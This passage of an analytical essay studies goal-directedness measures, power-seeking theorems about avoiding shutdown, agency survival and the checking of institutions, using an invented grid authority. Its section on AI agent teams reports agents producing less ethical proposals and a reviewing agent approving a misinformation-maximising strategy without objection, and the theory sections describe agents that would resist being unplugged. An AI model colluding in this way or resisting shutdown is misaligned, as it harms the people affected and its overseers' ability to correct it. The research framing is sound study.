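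The first trial also suggests that the board had some reason to be cautious all along. If it had cared only about the fee, it would have had no reason to change the threshold when the fee disappeared. Its reason for caution might be concern for the public, fear of blame, or a dislike of reading so many plans. The government could learn more by multiplying the damage by fifty, or by doubling it while the flat payment was in force. Kenton and colleagues state that, in general, an experiment can detect a goal only if the change it makes would alter the best policy for pursuing that goal.

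The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes. If the analyst left out the fee, the same procedure would label the savings as the goal, because it can only label variables that are in the model. The procedure also can't reliably count agents. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a human and a robot with a shared goal, it wrongly assigned all their decisions to one agent. So if Ana, Ben and Cho each want the fee, the first trial can't show whether the authority is a group agent or three people with the same motive.

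### Scoring the board in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that gives a degree instead of a yes or no. Like Pettit, they follow Dennett, and they count an ascribed goal as successful if it helps to predict the system. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the amount by which a supposed goal improves on random guessing:

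MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log (1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

Here U is the supposed goal, written as a score for each outcome, and π is the system's actual behaviour. D is each decision, Pa_D is what the system observes before making it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. π* is a model of how something pursuing U would behave, and the maximum is taken over models at every level of skill. For each achievable average score, the model is the most random behaviour that achieves it, which keeps assumptions beyond the goal to a minimum. In a single choice, this makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(β × its expected score). At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes more likely.

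MacDermott and colleagues consider another mouse, which can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Its MEG is 0.19 in natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options.

Suppose the invented board chooses each month between two plans that have passed, and picks the one with the higher fee 90 per cent of the time. The best-fitting model gives that plan a probability of 0.9. Its remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss, so the board's MEG for the fee is 1 − 0.469, or 0.53 bits. If the board's choice is also the safer plan 60 per cent of the time, the board's MEG for safety is 1 − 0.971, or 0.03 bits.

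Over a year of such choices, these scores add up to about 6.4 bits for the fee model and 0.35 bits for the safety model. Compared with coin tosses, the fee model would then make a typical record about 80 times as probable, and the safety model only about 1.3 times as probable.

A match of 60 per cent does not by itself show concern for safety, because the plan with the higher fee is sometimes also the safer one. In at least half of the months, the board must have taken a plan that was better on both counts. The months in which the two aims conflicted are the informative ones, and the figures imply that the board took the higher fee in at least 80 per cent of them. An auditor should therefore score those months separately.

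The measure gives the same score whether a system pursues a goal or works against it, so a board that took the lower fee 90 per cent of the time would also score 0.53 bits. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such a record is equally unlikely to be an accident, and they suggest making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

A harder problem is that the checker can hide what the board cares about. Suppose the goal is to run a plan whose certified risk is below 1 in 10,000. Both available plans have passed, so the board achieves this goal whichever it picks, and its MEG for the goal is zero even if its members worry a great deal about blackouts. An auditor who wants to measure the board's concern for safety would learn more from how it sets the threshold than from which plans it runs.

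### Where the tests disagree

Suppose the invented checker returns the correct verdict 99 per cent of the time, on safe and unsafe plans alike. This case has the same formal structure as the mouse that can see the cheese. The plan's safety corresponds to the cheese's location, the verdict to the mouse's move, and a correct verdict to getting the cheese. The checker's MEG for correct verdicts is 0.92 bits, well above the board's 0.53 bits for the fee, even though the frozen checker is not an agent by the causal test.

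MacDermott and colleagues warn about a similar problem. Any system that always responds to the same input in the same way gets the highest possible score if its supposed goal can be any function of its own outputs, so they advise against, for instance, scoring a language model on the text it produces. Scoring the checker on the grid instead, by whether its verdicts stop risky plans and let safe ones run, also gives 0.92 bits as long as the board obeys the verdicts.

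The reversed rule separates the goal of a safe grid from the goal of correct verdicts. If the board runs only the plans that fail the check, the checker's verdicts lead it to run risky plans and reject safe ones. With the minus sign added, the checker's score for a safe grid goes from 0.92 to −0.92, while its score for correct verdicts stays at 0.92. The checker was therefore never steering the grid, although while the board obeyed it, its record looked the same as if it were.

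The tests differ on whether the checker counts as goal-directed, but not on what it would do. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour under observed conditions, while the causal test examines how behaviour responds when its consequences change. The causal test matters more for a checker's safety, because people fear a checker that alters its verdicts to get a result. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could apply MEG to data from interventions, but leave this to future work.

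They also criticise the causal test because it requires the analyst to mark some variables as "mechanisms", such as the rule that places the cheese, without determining which variables deserve the label. The same mouse can therefore count as an agent or not depending on how someone draws the diagram. It seems natural to treat the authority's fee schedule as a mechanism and this month's fee as an ordinary variable, but that is a judgement.

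### When a group behaves like one agent

Neither test was designed to establish when separate parts, such as the board and the checker, form one agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) address this question in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They build a detailed model that includes every member of a group, and a simpler model that replaces the group with a single agent pursuing a goal. The group qualifies as a collective agent if both models give the same results under every change the analyst wants to consider.

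They apply this to the critic and its partner, the "actor", which takes whichever action the critic rates highest. The critic's only objective is to forecast rewards accurately, and the actor's is to do well by those forecasts, so neither is maximising the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple version with one decision, the pair still behaves exactly like a single agent that maximises the reward.

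This is the best formal support for the idea that a forecaster and a user can jointly pursue something that neither pursues alone. It doesn't transfer directly to the invented authority, because the critic forecasts what the pair ends up pursuing, whereas the checker forecasts blackouts and the board pursues fees. The critic also keeps learning. If it were frozen, it would go on recommending the action that was best before the world changed.

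Jørgensen and colleagues also show that, under some technical conditions, parts that never adapt cannot form an agent except in the trivial sense that anything "maximises" a score that is the same for every outcome. A frozen checker and a clerk who always runs the cheapest passing plan are parts of this kind. When fuel prices change, they may run a different plan, because a different one may have become the cheapest. But if the government began to pay the authority for expensive plans, they would still run the cheapest. In this respect they are like a thermostat, and whoever wrote the clerk's rule is in the position of its designers.

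A shared goal also doesn't turn several agents into one. Two departments of the hypothetical authority might both want to maximise its income. If both keep their old forecasting software, the authority earns £1 million. If both switch, it earns £2 million, but if only one switches, their systems don't match and it earns nothing. Neither department has a reason to switch alone, so the authority may keep earning £1 million. A single agent running both departments would switch both. Jørgensen and colleagues use a game of this form to show that agents with identical goals may still fail their test, even when each responds as well as possible to the other.

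How well a group can be modelled as a single agent also depends heavily on how its members reach decisions. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and checked how well a model that treated each country as one agent predicted the new pollution levels. When each country adopted its median vote, the model's error was 88.6 per cent smaller than that of a baseline that assumed no change. The error was 95.0 per cent smaller than the baseline's under a scheme that uses payments to make citizens report their preferences honestly, and 9.3 per cent larger when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country.

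The simulation was a proof of concept with deliberately simple citizens and no checker. Still, it suggests that an authority whose board adopted the median of its members' preferred thresholds might be easier to predict as a single agent than one that let a different member set the threshold each month, even if both used identical checkers.

### Whether the goal is only in the observer's model

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it.

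Their main reason is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that goes for cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. One can always add another condition to a goal and get a slightly different goal that fits the same behaviour. The invented board might want fees, fees this year, or fees as long as no newspaper notices.

An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues supports this worry. They computed the best possible behaviour in a small grid world, then made the task easier by enlarging the target area from one square to as many as four. The score for the official goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 18.9 with four, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. But when they searched for a goal that fitted the behaviour instead of specifying one, the score stayed high, because the behaviour also fitted a narrower goal that nobody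 had set, which was to reach the nearest target squares.

One reply is that different goals lead to different behaviour in some situation. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of two rats that will behave differently because, although both want a big yellow cheese, one also wants a small blue one and the other a small pink one. An experimenter who cares about the difference can look for a situation that reveals it, as the flat payment did for savings and fees. This process never ends, because one can always add another condition, but a regulator only needs to separate goals that call for different remedies. If the board wants fees, changing the fee should work, whether or not the board also cares about newspapers.

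Rajcic and Søgaard's second argument concerns systems that respond to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The authority faces the same problem because planners adapt to its threshold and the government adapts its fee. Jørgensen and colleagues can represent such interactions, but only by assuming that everyone settles into a stable pattern of responses. That assumption may be acceptable for three board members choosing among a few thresholds, but it seems much less acceptable for an entire electricity market.

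Attempts to find goals by looking inside a system have had mixed results. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the program did no better than chance. This is good evidence that one can't simply read a goal off a network's raw weights, but it doesn't rule out other traces of a goal inside the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes of a model's internal activity, and recovers information about where the agent is, where its goal is and which steps it plans to take. An institution's nearest equivalents to this internal activity are minutes and internal emails, which an auditor could compare with its choices, though people may write them with auditors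 in mind.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) instead distinguishes a machine, whose goal an outside observer specifies, from an autonomous organisation, whose most basic goal, remaining viable, comes from the organisation itself. If this is right, at least one goal doesn't depend on the observer. But the checker has no such goal, and the distinction doesn't help with the fee unless the authority needs the fee to remain viable.

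The choice of a model limits what the scores can mean but doesn't determine the result, as with the choice of a frame in Abel and colleagues' argument. The checker's 0.92 bits and the board's 0.53 come from different variables, so they don't show that the checker is more goal-directed than the board. But once the government has decided to vary the fee and watch the threshold, whether the threshold moves is a matter of fact, and someone who believed that the board cared only about safety would have wrongly predicted that it wouldn't.

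Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings, but they would rather observe how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations. In practice, this might be similar to the threshold experiment. A government could have the board run a simulated grid under several fee schedules, since few governments would change a grid operator's real fee just to see what happened. The board members would know it was an exercise, and might choose more cautiously than they do when the money is real.

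## Whether the institution comes to seek survival, money and jurisdiction

The fee is a goal that the government deliberately gave the invented authority. People also suspect that institutions acquire aims nobody gave them, above all to survive, have more money and control more things. AI theorists have argued that almost any capable agent would acquire such aims, whatever its original purpose. If that is true of institutions, an authority with a harmless checker would have a reason to want the checker applied to everything.

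### Why different goals might lead to the same means

Steve Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, even if its designers never mentioned survival. More money and computing power would help it too. Nick Bostrom gave a more general version in 2012, which Thorstad quotes in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Some things make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

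Thorstad separates the claim that something would help agents reach their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. A wider remit might well help the invented authority save money, since it could plan gas and electricity together. The board might still not seek one, whether because it expects lawsuits, dislikes the extra work or has never thought of the idea. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Whether taking on the gas network promotes cheap power may depend on what it is compared with. It might make cheap power more likely than doing nothing would, but less likely than spending the same effort on a better model of the grid.

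### A theorem about avoiding shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function scores each state, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping a range of options available is optimal for most reward functions. Many environments in which the agent can be shut down or destroyed have these symmetries.

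The underlying idea is mostly counting. Suppose the invented authority can steer itself into any of four lasting states: it closes, runs the grid alone, adds the gas network, or adds the water supply. Any four different scores can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. Closing gets the top score in only six of them, and in the other 18 the authority does best by staying open.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) calls such a set of reshuffled reward functions an orbit. It restates the earlier theorem as covering at least half of every orbit, and raises the fraction to three quarters in a case where the earlier work had proved only a half. It suggests that in a game as large as Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) stresses that the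 tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the environment, not from human-like motives. The tendency could therefore apply to an institution whose members had no ambition.

One of the theorem's conditions is that closure is final, and an institution meets it fairly well. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, consider it virtually impossible to recreate the same agency after abolishing it. Closing an authority eliminates the many options it had while open.

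It is much less clear that an institution acts optimally. A board that settles its threshold in one afternoon, with few people present, isn't following an optimal policy. The 2022 follow-up relaxes this condition to cover decision-makers that are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a setting changes the outcomes they steer towards. The fee might be such a setting, since changing it changes which plans the invented board prefers.

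A more serious difficulty is that the theorem counts reward functions but doesn't establish which one an institution has. Governments don't choose an authority's purpose at random. If a statute required the authority to close once batteries had made its work unnecessary, and the board cared about obeying the statute, the authority would have one of the six of the 24 reward functions that favour closing. Their rarity in the orbit wouldn't make this one less likely.

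The argument from symmetry also depends on whose options would be lost if the hypothetical authority closed. Ana, Ben and Cho could find other jobs, and another body could run the grid. A board member who only wants cheap power might be just as happy with that. The argument is strongest if the authority is a group agent that cares about its own future states, and much weaker if it is only three people with a tool.

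### What random desires would favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to investigate what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. Gallow found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or keep more choices open later. These biases are weaker and odder than a tendency to seek survival, money and power.

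A preference for leaving less to chance could count against expanding the hypothetical authority, because a small remit with a secure income may be more predictable than a large one that three other regulators dispute. The preference for having choices later does favour staying in operation, and perhaps taking on new work if the authority can drop it again. Money helps only insofar as it makes outcomes more certain or keeps choices available.

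Even the bias towards preserving desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality requires an agent only to take the means to its goals, not to keep the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal does not then fail at it, because it no longer has that goal.

The strength of such aims also matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of nation-states, which may seek power without destroying every competitor because they may also place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. An authority could similarly seek a somewhat larger remit and then stop. A regulator would need to know how much the authority would give up for more jurisdiction, and the abstract argument can't determine that.

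### A foundation that outlived its disease

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the American charity behind the March of Dimes, is the standard example of an organisation that kept going after reaching its goal. It raised money from a large network of volunteers to fight polio and paid for much of the work on Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved effective in 1955. In 1958 the foundation took up birth defects and arthritis instead of closing.

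In *The Volunteers* (1957), the sociologist David Sills studied local volunteers of the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis and found that some were attached to the organisation as well as to the cause. Sills called an organisation's adoption of a new goal after its old one "succession". In goal displacement, by contrast, an organisation begins to treat a means, such as its rules or its own growth, as the end.

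The foundation's history does not quite fit Omohundro's argument. The chess robot protects itself to keep pursuing the same goal, whereas the foundation stayed in operation but changed its goal. One explanation is that survival had become an aim in its own right. Another is that its members had always wanted to help sick children, and dismantling a working network would have been wasteful when there were other diseases to fight. To decide between these explanations, it would help to know whether the foundation would have handed its volunteers and donors to another charity that could use them better.

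A checker could make this kind of succession unusually easy. The foundation's network could raise money for almost any disease. Similarly, a proof checker can check certificates about almost anything that has a written world model and specification. If cheap batteries ended blackouts, the invented authority could offer to check plans for dams or railway signals the following year. It would need new engineers, but could keep its name, building, board and most of its software.

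The March of Dimes is a single case, so it can't show how often this happens. It is well known partly because it still exists, and textbooks are less likely to mention charities that closed after succeeding. Counts of government agencies are better evidence because they can include agencies that no longer exist.

### How long government agencies live

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, tested the common opinion that government agencies hardly ever die. The book compared the US federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, more than 400 in all. Only 27 had disappeared by 1973, which was 15 per cent of the agencies that existed in 1923, according to Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*.

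The design made agencies look more durable than they were. An agency founded in 1933 and abolished in 1943 did not exist in either of the years Kaufman compared, so he never counted it. The sample also contained only parts of executive departments, which may last longer than independent bodies. Kaufman admitted that the selection heavily favoured continuity.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, corrected the first problem by listing agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and following each from its founding. Of 426 agencies, 251 had been terminated before 31 December 1997. That is 59 per cent, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article gives 62 per cent. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government had abolished it together with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions had all changed.

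Politics explained many of the terminations. Lewis estimated that an agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 67 per cent higher when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency was created. The risk was also about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

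Measured death rates depend on what counts as a death. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed 12 articles and concluded that most public organisations eventually perish or lose their structural autonomy. Two of the studies covered 23 years each and found death rates of 58 and 71 per cent, but one counted changes of name and the other did not. Lewis also notes that an abolished agency's functions usually move to another agency. A checker could therefore outlast its operator and keep the same threshold and engineers at a different agency.

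These figures don't measure whether agencies want to survive, since a high death rate is compatible with a strong desire to survive. But they do show that whatever agencies do to protect themselves often fails, which is more useful to know when designing an authority.

Outsiders may also keep an institution alive. *Policy networks and the US congressional efforts to terminate four* (2012) compares four federal agencies that Congress tried to eliminate in the 1980s and 1990s. Congress eliminated three, including the regulators of airlines and of railways and trucking. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes partly to a vibrant network of supporters. The invented authority could likewise survive without any effort by its board if the planning companies that depend on its certificates lobbied to save it.

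### More money or a quieter life

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen proposed that the heads of bureaus try to maximise their budgets, because pay, reputation, power and patronage tend to rise with the budget. His model depends on the bureau knowing what its work costs when the politicians who fund it don't. Because the politicians also have no other supplier, the bureau can make them an all-or-nothing offer.

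Suppose that having the invented authority check one activity is worth £9.9 million a year to the government, and that each further activity checked is worth £0.2 million less than the one before. Checking an activity costs £6 million. The 20th activity is worth £6.1 million and the 21st £5.9 million, so the government does best with 20, for a net gain of £40 million. But if the authority offers only a choice between checking 40 activities for £240 million and checking none, the government has no reason to refuse, because checking 40 is worth £240 million to it. The authority ends up twice as large as it should be, and the government gains nothing.

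In this model, cheaper checking reduces excessive checking but leaves more excess money for an authority that can hide its costs. If a better checker lowers the cost of each activity to £2 million, the government does best with 40 activities. The authority can't profitably go beyond 50, because the 51st has a negative value to the government, so it is now only a quarter too large. But the 50 activities are worth £250 million to the government and cost £100 million, so an authority that could still hide its costs would have up to £150 million to spend on other things.

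The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that agency heads usually wanted growth. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he argued that they often prefer autonomy, meaning few rivals, a clear task and enough independence to do it in their own way. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for many years because he feared that it would expose agents to corruption, even though it would have brought the FBI more agents and money. New work can also bring new critics and a rival agency that thinks the work belongs to it.

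These views lead to different expectations for an authority whose checker could cover more and more activities.

| Proposal to the invented authority | Board that wants a larger budget | Board that wants autonomy | Board that only wants safe plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the gas network, with generous funding, alongside two other regulators | Accepts | Refuses, or asks for sole control | Accepts if its checks would add safety |
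| Check hospital generators, with little funding and a high risk of blame | Accepts for the extra money | Refuses | Accepts if nobody else would do it as well |
| Give battery plants and their funding to an equally competent body | Resists | Agrees if the plants cause trouble | Agrees |

The last row is probably the most informative. A board seldom admits that it wants a larger budget and can nearly always defend an expansion on safety grounds, but it has a harder time defending keeping work that somebody else would do equally well. Even this test can mislead, since people tend to sincerely believe that nobody else is as competent as they are.

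### Growth that other people impose

An authority's jurisdiction can also grow when nobody inside it wants it to. After a blackout, ministers might order the hypothetical authority to check water plants as well. Insurers might refuse to cover any factory without a certificate, and a court might treat the lack of one as negligence. Within ten years, half the economy could need the checker's approval, even if the board had objected to the extra work.

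For the people subject to the checker, the result might be the same as if the authority had schemed to get it, but the remedy would be different. A smaller budget or a new board would do little about growth that came from insurers, though a law limiting what a certificate could count for might work.

Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) offer some indirect evidence on the difference in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*. They followed 142 independent US agencies between 1933 and 2011, 74 of which ended. Every year they recorded whether an agency had added or removed purposes in its official mission, and whether Congress had passed a law that affected the agency. They treated a mission change as the agency's own initiative if it came before the law, and as a response if it came afterwards.

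Agencies that changed their mission a year before such a law had more than seven times the usual risk of ending, and those that changed it two years before had about four times the usual risk. Agencies that changed two years after a law had about an eighth of the usual risk. The number of purposes that an agency added or removed made no clear difference. Boin and colleagues conclude that agencies do better to wait for orders than to anticipate them.

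This counts against the idea that agencies protect themselves by expanding. However, agencies may change their mission because they are already in trouble and can see a hostile law coming, in which case the danger would have caused the change rather than the reverse. Mission changes one year ahead of a law also occurred in only about 1 per cent of the yearly records, so the estimates depend on few cases. A mission statement may also differ from what an agency does.

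The history of the Office of Technology Assessment supports the same conclusion. The office advised Congress on the effects of technology, so it was closer to a checking institution than most agencies are. Congress abolished it in 1995, officially to save money, but Carpenter and Lewis report that many Republicans resented its expansion into areas outside its charter, such as health care. The expansion had not harmed the office while Democrats controlled Congress.

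An authority that wanted to survive might therefore avoid seeking jurisdiction, at least openly. The instrumental aims can conflict, and in a democracy the safest course may be to do a narrow job well and let other people ask for its powers to be extended. The checker's reach could still grow if they did.

### Courts, legislatures and budgets

The agency studies suggest some ways to restrain an institution from outside. In the models of Boin and colleagues, a sunset clause, which gives an agency an end date or another condition for closing, raised the yearly risk of ending by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8. Sunset clauses are meant to do this, and the result shows that they had an effect. The invented authority's statute could end its power over each activity after ten years unless parliament renewed it. Parliament could then let the authority's power over the gas network lapse without abolishing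 the authority.

Carpenter and Lewis found that over an agency's first 50 years, the risk of termination peaks at about five years. They attribute this to politicians waiting to learn about an agency before closing it, because closure is expensive and hard to reverse. They also found that terminations are less common when deficits are high. A shortage of money therefore restrains agencies less than one might expect, because closing an agency costs money at first and its work often has to continue elsewhere.

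A budget restrains an agency only if someone else controls the budget. The hypothetical authority is funded by a fee that rises with savings, so a legislature that disliked its conduct would have to change the fee by law instead of voting it less money the next year. A separate danger is that the fee might influence the verdicts.

Courts can stop an authority from acting outside its legal powers, but they generally have to wait until someone sues. A planner whose proposal the checker rejected would have a reason to sue. The people a blackout would harm might not know that a plan had passed under a loose threshold, and each would have only a small stake. Litigation might therefore push an authority to pass more plans, even if the judges were impartial.

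Outside controllers may misuse stronger powers over a checking authority. Lewis's findings suggest that a statute protects an agency from politicians who want to close it. This protection could be valuable to a checking authority, because a minister who can abolish it at will can also pressure it to approve a favourite project. But the same protection would help an authority that had begun to pursue its own expansion. One compromise is to protect individual verdicts from ministers while letting parliament decide the authority's jurisdiction and lifespan.

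### Members who refuse, resign or speak out

An institution also needs its own staff to carry out its decisions. If the invented board wanted to run a plan that the checker had rejected, an engineer would have to edit the specification and someone in the control room would have to start the plan. Either could refuse, resign or tell a journalist. Resignation alone is a weak restraint, since the authority can hire someone more willing. It is a stronger restraint if the person who leaves is hard to replace or explains publicly why they left.

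Outsiders can find it difficult to judge whether this restraint is working. Suppose the invented authority dismisses two engineers who had told an outside auditor that its storm data were out of date. It says that they also passed on confidential details of the grid's weak points, and that it would have dismissed anyone who did this.

The engineers reply that the auditor couldn't have understood the problem without those details, and that informing auditors was part of their job. They think the board wanted to protect its fee.

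An outsider who heard only these two accounts couldn't tell who was right. An authority can have good reasons to keep such details secret, and an engineer can break a reasonable rule for a good purpose. Even if the authority dismissed the two for exactly the reasons it gave, the remaining staff may have fewer frank conversations with auditors if they believe such conversations could get them dismissed. The dismissals also wouldn't show that the authority as a whole was protecting itself, because a single manager could have made the decision for private reasons.

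The authority could reduce the problem by writing down in advance what its engineers may disclose and to whom, and by having an outside body decide any dismissal that involves such a disclosure. Otherwise the board would be judging people who had just reported on it.

### Dissent in teams of AI agents

In experiments by Shen and colleagues, teams of AI agents served business aims better than single agents but behaved less ethically. The experiments are relevant here because some of the agents objected. Ten of the 12 tasks went to a simulated consultancy, where agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed one another and produced a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In the other two tasks, agents acting as a manager and several programmers built one program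 to recommend news articles and another to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

A single agent that objected to a consultancy task could refuse it, so no harmful proposal was produced. When an agent in a team objected, the others worked without it. However, refusals did not explain most of the gap in ethics scores. When Shen and colleagues removed them from the results for Claude Opus 4.1, about 78 per cent of the gap remained.

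Review by other agents did not help much either. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed an evaluation strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may lead each agent to treat ethics as another agent's responsibility.

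They also tried 90 variations of the consultancy, with between three and 16 agents in flat, hierarchical and other structures. The gap did not depend strongly on the structure, but proposals were more ethical, and less effective as business, when a larger share of the agents had ordinary instructions rather than instructions to ignore ethics. This is at least consistent with the idea that members can restrain an organisation, provided that there are enough of them and the others can't work around them.

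Human offices also split up work and leave awkward colleagues off emails, so the experiments suggest what to look for in a human-staffed operator, but they are weak evidence of how often these things happen there. An excluded engineer can go to a regulator, a union or a newspaper, and can be sued or prosecuted for going along with something illegal, whereas the excluded agents could do little except send more emails. But people often keep quiet to protect their mortgages and careers, and the agents had neither. The experiments also did not measure whether the teams sought survival, money or jurisdiction for themselves.

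### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and others, argues that states and companies serve human interests partly because people vote and pass laws, but also because these institutions have depended on people's work and cooperation. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers, so neither can neglect people entirely. If AI systems could do most of this work, institutions would have less reason to keep people content, and votes and laws might also become less effective. This could happen gradually, without any AI system seizing power or anybody intending it.

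This is an argument about where economic and political pressures would lead, not a measurement. It also makes Ammann's question about stewardship at ARIA more pressing, since an institution could drift away from the people it serves simply by needing them less. The danger is by definition smaller for a fully human-staffed operator, because it still needs its staff.

A non-agentic checker can still reduce the number of people an institution needs. Suppose that 40 engineers used to examine the invented authority's plans by hand, and that five now maintain the checker. A board that wanted to carry out a dangerous plan used to have to get it past many of the 40, any of whom might have objected, but now the board may need only one person with permission to edit the threshold.

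The checker also restrains the institution, because nobody can sway it with flattery, threats or promises of promotion. As long as its settings stay the same, it may well be harder to get around than 40 tired engineers. The danger lies mostly in the power to change those settings. The authority could require several engineers to approve each change, send a record of it to an outside auditor, and protect anyone who refuses from dismissal. This would be slower and more expensive than letting one person make the changes, and the board would probably raise that when it next reviews the budget.

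## How an institution's interests reach the verdicts of a passive instrument

Requiring several signatures to change the checker's settings protects only the settings. An operator that wants more plans to pass can still influence what goes into the checker and what happens to its answers, while the checker continues to return correct verdicts about whatever it receives.

### Ways around an honest checker

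Suppose the invented grid authority uses a proof checker that never makes a mistake, and the authority's board wants more cheap plans to pass. The board has several options.

| What the authority changes | Example | Does a machine-checked proof prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Leave worn cables out of the equipment records | No |
| World model | Commission five storm models and use the mildest | No |
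| Specification | Count only blackouts that last more than an hour | No |
| Threshold | Pass plans at 1 in 5,000 | No, though the change is visible if the certificate states the figure |
| Override | Declare an emergency and run a rejected plan | No, though the plan will have no certificate |
| Use of results | Publish the passes and file away the rejections | No |
| The verdict itself | Record a pass that the checker never gave | Yes, if outsiders can rerun the check |

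A proof protects well against a forged verdict, because anyone with the plan, the certificate and the checker can repeat the check. But the other changes either leave every certificate valid or bypass the checker.

An institution's interests can reach the verdicts without anyone lying. Suppose five consultants model the storm risk honestly and independently, and each is as likely to estimate too high as too low. The lowest estimate will be below the true risk unless all five are above it, which happens with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. A board that always picks the model with the lowest estimate will therefore underestimate the risk about 97 per cent of the time. Its members may sincerely believe they are picking the most modern model.

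This shows that such routes exist, but not how often institutions use them. The best evidence on that comes from older kinds of checking.

### Auditors who work for the plants they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. To prevent abuse, the state already required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could revoke the certificate of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

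Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a two-year scheme. The researchers chose an auditor at random for each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to these back-checks.

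The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges made the same kind of unannounced visit to a sample of these plants, which let the researchers compare the reports with actual pollution under both arrangements.

Under the old arrangement, the reports were often false. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59 per cent of the back-check readings were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance about 85 per cent of the time, while back-checks found it 56 per cent of the time. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors had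 probably not taken all the readings they reported.

The new scheme reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though its auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come simply from more honest firms joining the scheme.

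The plants then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the scheme was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the others. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it was concentrated among the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this to how the regulator enforced the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the average effect depends on a few extremely dirty plants, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings.

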